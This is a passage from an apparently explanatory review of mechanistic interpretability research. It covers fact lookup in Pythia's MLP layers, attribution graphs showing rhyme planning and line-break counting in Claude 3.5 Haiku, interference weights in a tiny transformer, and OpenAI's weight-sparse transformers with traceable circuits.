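The search also found one fairly interpretable neuron, in layer 5. It is more active on a random baseball player than on a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Fixing its activation at its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which means the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 85% to 75%. The neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal that is already present. It also responds to the "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links", so "baseball" doesn't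 fully describe it.

### Why the team stopped

By then the project had taken six to seven months of full-time work. The surviving hypothesis, that the layers partly scramble names and partly look them up, was too vague to refute. According to the Google DeepMind team, every specific idea that failed had many close variants that had not been ruled out, and these were often harder to test.

The experiment had only 1,500 facts for 50,000 neurons, so many different explanations could fit the data, but more data might not have helped. Nanda and colleagues also trained small MLPs to map pairs of integers to random labels, a task for which they could generate as much data as they liked, and found these MLPs no easier to interpret. They came to suspect that this kind of lookup might be fundamentally uninterpretable, but said they were far from ruling out an explanation.

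They recommended treating the early layers as a black box that turns a multi-token name into a useful vector, much as the embedding table does for a single token. Nanda later called the results fairly negative, but still counted the analysis of the surrounding circuit among the work on factual recall that he trusted most.

### Does a table of facts have a shorter description?

Nanda and colleagues think the task itself made success unlikely. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help the model work out that George Brett played baseball, so it needs something like a separate entry for each person.

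Information theory makes this precise. Suppose someone assigns 1,500 people to three sports at random. There are 3¹⁵⁰⁰ possible assignments, so singling out one of them takes about

log₂(3¹⁵⁰⁰) = 1,500 × log₂(3) ≈ 2,380 bits

A clever code can't avoid this except for a few assignments, because there are so few short descriptions. Fewer than one assignment in 500 has a description even 10 bits below the average length. The table for addition modulo 113 is much larger, with 12,769 entries of about 6.8 bits each, or roughly 87,000 bits, but a few lines of trigonometry can replace it because its entries follow a rule.

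The calculation sets only a small minimum length for an explanation. For a reader who already has the names in order, it is 2,380 bits, or about 300 bytes, the size of a short paragraph. The five MLP layers have around 256 million weights, because each of the 50,000 neurons reads from and writes to 2,560 dimensions. The layers also store many other facts, but even 50,000 facts of this kind would need only about 10 kilobytes. So the arbitrariness of the facts cannot by itself explain why the layers are so hard to read.

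A lookup table can be readable, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that an MLP can recall facts perfectly with three dedicated neurons for each pair of a subject and a possible answer. For 1,500 athletes and three sports, that design would take 13,500 neurons. Anyone could read it because every neuron belongs to a known entry, but it would use more than a quarter of the neurons in the five layers to store only each athlete's sport.

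Real models seem to store facts much more compactly. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models store facts at the best rate information theory allows, up to a constant factor, and that earlier accounts of fact storage could not explain this. The paper gives a formula for an MLP that achieves the same scaling without any training. This MLP needs 15 to 63 times fewer parameters than earlier constructions to store the same number of facts. Efficient storage is therefore possible with a method that people understand, but trained models may not use that method.

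The Google DeepMind team also made a stronger argument, about the steps inside the lookup rather than its length. In a task of pure memorisation, no general property of the input helps with the answer, so the intermediate steps have no useful general property to represent. A neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge is itself a small lookup table, and the network adds up the outputs of thousands of such neurons.

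This argument is sound for random labels but weaker for facts about the world. Many memorised facts come with rules of thumb. For example, most English nouns add an "s" in the plural, and speakers memorise the exceptions. Facts about one person are also related, since someone who plays for the Chicago Bulls plays basketball. The team acknowledged such cases and expected that a model's intermediate steps could then be partly meaningful. They had picked athletes' sports because the task seemed close to pure memorisation, although the surname alone gives some information about the sport.

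### One cell or many layers

Research from 2026 gives conflicting impressions of how localized the lookup is. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that represent one person or place. For each of 200 well-known entities, they picked the neuron that was most strongly and consistently active across different prompts about it. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. The neuron for Barack Obama also ranked first for most misspellings and variants of his name.

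To test a neuron's role, the researchers multiplied its activation by a negative number. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 cut the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a comparably specific effect. For these, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", gave the model an average entity's vector at that position, and switched on the matching neuron. A correct answer appeared among the model's top five tokens for 63.3% of 109 questions that it could answer with the real name, compared with 1.8% when they switched on the wrong neuron.

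These results are striking next to the failed search in Pythia, but they don't overturn it. Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 removes its usual contribution and also pushes the stream away from the entity, so the test shows more clearly that the neuron can disrupt recall than that recall needs it. The researchers also tuned the strength of the injected activation for each entity. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models, and the clearest ones involved popular entities. Even if a neuron identifies Obama, later layers may retrieve the facts about him.

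In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) found that several layers usually contribute to recalling a fact. On the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's vector through only a few layers and gave the others data from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers. They repeated this until they had a set in which every layer was necessary.

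In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, recalling most facts required more than one layer, and the necessary layers were often not adjacent. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers, usually longer and deeper than the one the model normally uses. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit can therefore succeed at any necessary layer, including one that doesn't store the fact. Their method can show that a layer is needed but not what it does. The layer may look up part of the fact or only prepare the vector for a later layer.

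*Darkness Visible* (2026) makes a similar distinction within a single MLP layer. It identifies 27 neurons that route information and can be interpreted individually, but classifies about 3,040 others as entangled because they encode knowledge.

### Distributed but readable

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic challenged the idea that a fact distributed across many neurons can't be interpreted. They revisited fact recall as one of three standard objections to studying single neurons. They examined both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the model's output, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off.

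Shone and Dunlap agree that facts are distributed, because making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But they find that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, and they conclude that the model recalls facts through several interpretable paths. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model toward "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron is active doesn't mention "John", so a researcher who relied on it would miss a role that is obvious from the output.

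This is a serious objection to the claim that individual neurons can't be interpreted when facts are distributed across many of them. It is also compatible with much of what the Google DeepMind team found. Their baseball neuron represented a concept related to the answer, and they expected partial versions of the answer to appear before the lookup was complete.

It doesn't yet explain how the weights recognise a name, which is the question the 2023 project failed to answer. The "John" neuron has a clear output, but that doesn't explain why both a password cracker and a Gospel activate it. The neuron is also near the end of a 32-layer model, whereas the obstacle in Pythia was in layers 2 to 6. "Generally related" is a looser standard than prediction, too, since many neurons could count as related to basketball without determining which athletes the model says play it. A full answer would have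 to predict from a name and the weights which of these neurons activate, and so which sport the model will give.

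## Counting characters and planning rhymes: circuits traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Google DeepMind team wanted to explain how a model recalls the sport of any athlete it knows. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic set themselves the narrower task of tracing how a model produces a single token on a single prompt, and they record the result in an attribution graph. Working on one prompt at a time also helps them avoid interference weights, which clutter any description meant to hold for all prompts.

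### From a model to a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to make such a graph. They begin by training a cross-layer transcoder, a set of sparsely active features that stands in for all of the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. If xₗ is the stream at layer l, the features there have the activations

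aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

and the transcoder's estimate of the output of MLP layer l is

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ a₁ + D₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ aₗ

The matrix E determines what each feature reads, and D determines what it writes. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Features that write to many layers shorten the graphs. In one example, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. The largest transcoder for Claude Haiku 3.5 had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

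The transcoder is too inaccurate to simply replace the MLP layers. When Ameisen and colleagues tried this in a small 18-layer model, the modified model's top prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts, which excluded any that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. So for each prompt they study, they add back whatever the transcoder misses, as an error term at every layer and position. They also fix the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values from the original run. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may respond differently once anything changes.

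With these parts fixed, the connections between features are linear. The influence of feature s on a later feature t is

aₛ × wₛₜ

where w adds up all the direct routes from s to t, through the residual stream and through attention heads. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it adds 2 to that feature's input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They convert each feature's inputs into shares that add up to 1, multiply the shares along every path to the output, and keep the features with the largest totals. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the features and reduces the explained proportion of behaviour by 20%. They then sort the remaining features into groups by hand and label them.

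The finished graph is a hypothesis that researchers test by changing features in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues did this for a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin", though "Dallas" also has a direct connection to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento", so the model does use the middle step.

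### Planning a rhyme

Language models write one token at a time, so Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end of a line. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

The graph for "rabbit" contradicted the researchers' expectation. Features for the sound of "it" activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku has written any of the second line. These features then feed into a "say rabbit" feature at the end of the second line.

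The researchers tested this by changing features at the line break only. They suppressed features by setting them to −10 or −15 times their normal activation, and then looked at how Haiku would complete "His hunger was like a starving":

| Change at the line break | Most likely endings |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | crab, it 7%; rat 6% |
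| Suppress both, add "green" | green 17%, gremlin green 14%, rat's green 10% |
| Suppress "rhymes with *it*" | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% |
| Suppress "rhymes with *it*", add "rhymes with *ee*" | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% |

The planned word also affects the words that lead up to it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which make "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku continued "His hunger was" with "a powerful habit". When they added "green" and had Haiku rewrite the whole line, 73% of 500 samples ended in "green".

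Strong suppression can disrupt a model in other ways, as with the Obama neuron, but general disruption would not explain why Haiku wrote a different line to suit the new ending. It also would not explain why adding "green" worked only at the line break.

It is less certain how often Haiku plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the transcoder lacked the right features or Haiku had not planned. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

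### The same test on open models

Several groups have since re-implemented attribution graphs for open models, according to a review on Neuronpedia, which hosts such graphs. Attempts to find rhyme planning in open models have had mixed results.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. As in Haiku, adding a feature for a different rhyme word had an effect at only one position. But that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme word. Random features also had their strongest effects at the final token, so the position alone is not evidence of planning. When Jacopin injected a word at the line break, the model began 703 of 720 lines with that word, and the rhyme stayed the same.

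These results could reflect poor tools, because the open transcoders are far smaller than Anthropic's and Jacopin had to choose features by the words they promote. Jacopin avoided this problem in another experiment by copying the entire residual stream at the line break, at every layer, from a matching poem with a different rhyme. This should carry over any plan stored there, in whatever form. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. Jacopin treats this as limiting where the finding applies, not refuting it.

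Model size may explain part of the difference. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui examined three model families at more than ten sizes. They could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line boundary in all three, more clearly in larger models, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information. According to Jacopin, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reproduces rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and argues that planning emerges as models grow.

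*What’s the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Its method takes the average difference between activations for two rhymes and adds it to the model's activations. This added vector can be stronger than anything the model produces by itself, so the results may show only that a model can follow a plan it is given. Copying activations from a real poem is a better test of whether the model makes its own plans.

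### Where the graphs fail

By Lindsey and colleagues' account, even the graphs for the successful quarter of prompts captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The most serious gap is that the graphs don't explain why a head attends where it does. The method fixes the attention patterns, so a graph shows only what information the head moved. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but leaves out the matching of the two "Aunts". The newer method therefore misses the main step of an induction head, the circuit that researchers understand best. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph likewise shows that Haiku copied the letter B but not how it identified 1945 as the right answer.

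An attention score can be broken down into contributions from pairs of features, one at the current position and one at the earlier position. If 100 features are active at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for every head. In July 2025, Anthropic published a method that explains attention patterns through such interactions and adds them to attribution graphs.

Error terms are another obstacle. The largest Haiku transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 22%, and a graph does not show what produces an error term. On a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, nearly everything active on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace why Haiku refused.

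The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity determines the answer. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Lindsey and colleagues found this by comparing a question about Michael Jordan's sport with one about an invented Michael Batkin. When they strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a sport, often chess. But activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question did not make it refuse, although the graph suggested it would.

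The method had not been scaled to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. Each graph explains only one output token, while a chain of reasoning can run for paragraphs. Reading a graph also takes a few hours, even for prompts of a few dozen words, according to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

Part of this work is grouping features that are narrower than the concept of interest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a way to automate some of the grouping.

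*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) addresses the problem of length by building a graph for each turn of a conversation. In one test, a model received twelve paragraphs of instructions and then eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. For every question, the relevant paragraph had a larger share of the influence than it had for a neutral question. This shows which instruction mattered but doesn't explain step by step how the model reached its answer, and the prompt was artificial. The one-quarter success rate was for the tools of March 2025, and these extensions address several of the reasons it was so low.

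### The right output by the wrong mechanism

A transcoder learns to reproduce what an MLP layer outputs, and it could do so by a different method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a simple case in which this happens. The original layer takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random lists learns almost exactly these neurons. When Olah made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear 5% of the time, the transcoder developed a feature just for that list, although the layer processes it like any other.

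The sparsity penalty favours the memorised answer because it needs only one active feature for the repeated list, while the faithful method needs three. A simplified version of the memorising feature would compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and write the result in the first three places. On the repeated list, both methods return (1, 1, 1). If x₁ rises to 1.1, the original returns (1.1, 1, 1) but the memorising feature returns (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). A graph built on this feature would wrongly show the first number influencing the second and third outputs.

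As a possible remedy, Olah added a penalty for differences between how the transcoder's outputs and the layer's outputs respond to small changes in the input. This removed the memorising feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah presents the work as preliminary and doesn't expect matching the layer's responses perfectly to be the right goal for real models, because superposition produces many small responses not worth copying.

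*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known circuit, that cross-layer transcoders can represent a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, and that common sparsity penalties encourage this. In the Dallas example, this would connect "Dallas" directly to "Austin" and leave out "Texas". The paper also offers preliminary evidence that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes lead to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour in real language models.

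Tests on the original model are the main protection against such errors. Ameisen and colleagues switched off one feature at a time and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The agreement was good but far from exact (a rank correlation of 0.72). When they made the same change in the original model and in its replacement, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged considerably over further layers. Their tests of particular mechanisms are also coarse. The researchers usually change a whole group of features at once and choose the layer where the change has the largest effect.

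### Counting characters along a curve

Much of the text that models learn from has lines of limited width, as in old emails, source code and court rulings. To continue such text, a model has to predict where each line will break. It receives tokens without any information about how many characters they contain, so it must learn to count characters.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and Haiku adapted to each width by the third line. In their main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more characters, including its space and full stop, so it doesn't fit. Haiku correctly predicts a line break.

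In outline, the attribution graph shows that Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line and the width of earlier lines, combines the two to estimate how many characters remain, and compares this estimate with the length of the next word.

Ten features, each active over a different range, represent the current character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so a count of 50 activates both. Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150. These averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. When the researchers replaced the part of the stream in these six dimensions with the average for a different count, Haiku's prediction about the line break changed.

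A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps the vectors for all the counts at similar lengths and still separates them. If the model stored the count as a distance along a straight line, neighbouring counts would need enough space between them to stand out from noise, so the vector for 150 would be enormously longer than the vector for 1. A separate direction for every count would avoid this but take up 150 dimensions.

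The curve also makes comparison possible. On a straight line, the product of query and key would grow with either the count or the width, so it would have no peak where the two match. Now suppose that the model places a count c on a circle at an angle of 2c degrees and a line width k at 2k degrees. Their dot product is

cos(2(c − k))

which is highest when c equals k. If the head first rotates the count by 10°, the dot product becomes

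cos(2(c + 5 − k))

and is highest when exactly five characters remain. This works for every width. At a limit of 50 the peak is at 45, and at a limit of 80 it is at 75.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this with the real curves. The token for a line break carries the width of the line it ended, and the current token carries the number of characters so far in its line. Each of these boundary heads rotates one curve relative to the other, so it attends to the earlier line break when the current line is almost full.

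A single circle gives a blunt comparison. Adding circles that turn two and three times as fast makes it sharper:

| Distance from the peak, in characters | One circle (2 dimensions) | Three circles (6 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| 60 | −0.50 | 0.00 |

The values for three circles fall below zero and then rise again. Gurnee and colleagues observed the same pattern, called ringing, in Haiku and showed that it follows from fitting many distinct points into few dimensions. Ringing is the same kind of unwanted overlap as that between the corners of the pentagon in superposition. Circles only approximate Haiku's curve, but they describe it almost as well as the best possible summary with the same number of dimensions.

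One boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters remain, because its output is about the same with 5 remaining as with 17. Haiku uses sets of about three heads, each with a different rotation, and their combined output distinguishes all the values near the end of a line.

The final decision is simpler. Haiku stores the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, like the two axes of a chart. A straight line separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. In the example, 8 characters remain and the word needs 10, so the point falls on the line-break side. On real text, this rule ranks a place where the line should break above one where it shouldn't 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from Haiku's guesses about the next word.

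Producing the count was the most complicated step. For the first few tokens of a line, a counting head attends to the previous line break, and after that it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so a head that switched after eight tokens, for example, would indicate whether the line had passed roughly 32 characters. Different heads switch at different points, and each corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the count, and 11 heads across the first two layers account for 97%.

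Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker used in records of changes to source code. Based on this account, Gurnee and colleagues expected that putting "@@" into ordinary prose would disturb the count, and it did disrupt the line-break prediction. They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had only a moderate effect, and most of the few that caused serious disruption came from code. Few other descriptions of circuits in large models have passed a test on inputs so different from the ones used to develop them.

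### Ten features or one curve

The ten counting features and the curve describe the same thing. Each feature covers a stretch of the curve, and a mixture of the two or three features active at once gives a position in between. With only these ten features, Gurnee and colleagues reconstructed the average vectors for all 150 counts quite closely, apart from slight kinks near each feature.

Once the model computes something, the description in terms of features becomes much longer than the one in terms of curves. Describing a boundary head in terms of features requires listing how strongly each feature for the count interacts with each feature for the width. Ten of each would make a hundred numbers, which look like a dense web of connections. In terms of curves, the head performs one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length a complexity tax. The description using ten features is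 accurate, unlike the memorising feature in Olah's toy model, but it is longer than it needs to be.

The line-breaking study shows that a transcoder can break a smooth computation into pieces, but it doesn't establish that Haiku's table entries for addition arose this way.

The shorter description was hard to find without the longer one. Gurnee and colleagues first tried patching and trained readouts, but made little progress because they were looking for quantities that Haiku doesn't represent separately. The features led them to the right quantities, though they couldn't tell the features apart until they tested them on text wrapped at known widths. The geometric approach also requires a quantity that researchers can vary and measure. For the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as predicting "aluminum", they relied on features alone. They did not work out how Haiku combines the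 widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles multi-token words.

They suspect that the mechanism is so clean because line breaking is common in the training data and Haiku does it well. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar checked whether three open models represent bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers with similar curves. They found clean curves where a single token reveals the quantity. Where the model has to combine information from several positions or infer the quantity from meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. Haiku's character count doesn't fit this pattern, because the model has to add up token lengths across a whole line but still represents the total as a clean curve.

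## Reading circuits from weights: an ordinary small model and models trained with few connections

An explanation based on a model's weights would be more general than an attribution graph, which covers a single prompt, because the weights are the same for every prompt. Interference weights make such an explanation harder to produce. Anthropic's researchers have measured these interference weights in a small ordinary model, while researchers at OpenAI have trained models with so few connections that people can trace some of them one by one.

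### Why a model has connections it doesn't need

A virtual weight is the direct effect of one part of a model on a later part. Many virtual weights are only side effects of other connections, so not every one can be read as a line of a program, such as "after 'IN', make 'E' more likely".

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, explain where these side effects come from by re-examining the toy networks that demonstrated superposition. Ideally, each of the five features in the pentagon network would have a connection of strength 1 to its own readout and no connection to the other four. But the features' directions overlap, so none of the 25 virtual weights is zero. Five of them connect features to their own readouts, and the other 20 are interference.

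Further training could not remove all of the unwanted weights, because the connections pass through only two dimensions. Every row in the table of virtual weights is therefore a mixture of the same two rows, while the ideal table needs five independent rows. A language model has the same problem on a larger scale. Finding the right features doesn't solve it, because the unwanted weights connect those features.

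In the pentagon, the useful weights are easy to recognise because they are the largest. Olah and colleagues built a harder network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in which an output could depend on several inputs. Its useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no threshold could separate them. Comparing separately trained networks may distinguish them better. When the researchers trained a simpler toy network twice from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

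It is unclear whether an explanation can leave out interference weights, because they affect the model's output. One hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably mostly ignore these weights because they don't benefit the model, but say this claim needs serious scrutiny.

### A harmful connection in a one-layer model

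In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a real but very small transformer. It has one layer, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and 2.9 million parameters. They trained it on English text and computer code. The model has no normalisation, so the direct effect of one part on another is an exact product of matrices. They used a transcoder with 4,096 features to describe the MLP layer and added back the transcoder's errors.

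They then wrote out every virtual weight. The model knows 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, which makes 5,120 possible inputs, and it has four attention heads. The number of virtual weights follows from these figures:

| Connection | Calculation | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logit, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
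| Feature to logit | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Query to key | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |
| Input to logit, through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature, through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |

The virtual weights total about 331 million, more than a hundred times the number of parameters, so training can't set each one separately. For example, the 16.8 million direct connections from tokens to logits all come from the 2.1 million parameters in the token vectors and the output matrix.

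The model's training text includes paper titles in capital letters, and it can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter. Once the input reaches "IN", the next token should be "E". Three paths contribute to the prediction, and none of them ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current input gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". The model can still predict "E" because it is the only token that scores fairly well on all three.

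The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is stranger still, because it raises the logit of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Any effect this weight has therefore makes the prediction worse. To correct it, training would have to change the vector for "IN" or the vector for "utions", and each also determines thousands of other connections.

Turner and colleagues believe this is the first interference weight identified in a trained transformer by its effect on the training loss. The example doesn't rely on the transcoder, because tokens and logits already have known meanings, so doubts about features found by a second network don't apply to it.

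### Effect on the output and effect on the loss

To find such weights systematically, Turner and colleagues gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove the weight, so it is negative for a harmful weight, whose removal lowers the loss.

For a weight w that leads directly to a token's logit, the effectiveness is approximately

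½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activity of the weight's source (1 when the relevant input token is present) and p is the probability that the model gives to the target token. Removing the weight changes the loss at one position by

log(1 − p(1 − e⁻ˢʷ)) + (sw if the target is the right token, otherwise 0)

and averaging this over the training text gives the helpfulness.

Take two invented weights from the same token. The first is large but leads to a token that is never right, and to which the model already gives almost no probability. The second is half as large and leads to a plausible token. Each time the source token occurs, their average scores are:

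| Weight | Probability of target | How often target is right | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | never | 0.0002 | −0.00009 |
| 1 | 20% | 20% of the time | 0.08 | 0.065 |

The smaller weight is 400 times as effective as the larger one. The larger weight is harmful, but it increases the loss so little that training does almost nothing to correct it.

The real weights from "IN" follow this pattern. The weight to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and the others near the top were also plausible continuations in capitals.

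The largest weights are sometimes helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, they raise the logits of Chinese punctuation and of the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Another feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights lead to Arabic tokens. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves the Arabic tokens down the list, though some harmful weights remain near the top.

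The largest positive weights into a third feature, which is active at line breaks in repeated blocks of code, come from positions in the text. These weights have little effect because attention brings in a second position signal that almost exactly cancels the first. Measuring effectiveness therefore corrects the wrong explanation that weight size alone would suggest, which is that the feature detects a token's position. The effective weights are negative ones from spaces and similar tokens. They stop the feature from becoming active at tokens other than line breaks, while attention supplies the information that the text is code of the right kind.

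### How much remains after filtering

If most virtual weights were interference, researchers could remove them and read the rest. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 1% of its value. Removing 85% raised the loss by about 0.07 nats. Harmless interference is therefore very common.

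But the 30% of weights that remain after the first of these cuts still number about 99 million, 34 times the original model's parameter count. When the researchers cut the weights to roughly that count, the model performed much worse.

They also measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights over a billion tokens. About half (47.6%) had positive mean helpfulness, and 12.7% had no effect. The helpful weights in the sample did about 13 times as much good as the harmful ones did damage, which is evidence that most of these values are not noise. Even when Turner and colleagues counted only weights whose helpfulness was statistically distinguishable from zero, tens of percent were helpful. That leaves tens of millions of weights to interpret in a one-layer model.

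An explanation has to cover far fewer weights if it may leave out the least important ones. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the model's weights (about 8 million) provide 90% of the total helpfulness, while 13.6% (about 45 million) are needed for 99%. Greenblatt's demand that an explanation recover around 99% of performance would therefore be hard to meet here. Both figures come from adding up the effects of single weights, and removing millions together could have a different effect.

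Better rankings are possible in toy networks. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trained a method to rank the virtual weights in a version of Olah and colleagues' harder network. Leaving out the harmful weights gave a lower loss than the complete network. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better ranking would make their language model readable, because too many of its weights are helpful.

They conclude that researchers need a better basis, meaning a different set of units for describing the model's connections. The same model can have many connections in one basis and few in another. For instance, grouping tokens by language or part of speech might turn thousands of separate weights into one rule, such as that tokens ending a word lead to tokens beginning a new one. Similarly, the circuit for modular multiplication looked disordered until researchers described it in terms of logarithms. Nobody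 has found such a basis for this language model. Its current units are also flawed, since several of the transcoder's features are polysemantic and the four attention heads probably are too.

### Training a model with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be exactly zero. This avoided the need to filter an existing model.

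After every training step, their procedure keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If a row of four weights is 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and only two can be kept, it becomes 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. The zeroed weights still receive updates, so a connection can return if an update makes its weight large enough. The procedure allows all the weights to be nonzero at first and gradually lowers the limit, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Activations are restricted less severely, with only a quarter at each location allowed to be nonzero.

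Training a model with few connections prevents many interference weights. The residual stream consists of separate numbers, or channels. If one neuron writes only to channels 3 and 7 and a later neuron reads only channels 5 and 9, the virtual weight between them is zero. In an ordinary model, neurons typically write to and read from all the channels, so nearly every pair has some direct connection, useful or not. Having few connections also makes a model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

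To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks that require the model to choose between two continuations. They gave every node an on/off switch. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or one place where a layer reads or writes a channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task with every other node fixed at its average over the training text. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer.

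In one task, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key, so the final token attends to the opening mark. The head uses the second neuron's signal as the value, so it copies the type of mark. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value a single one.

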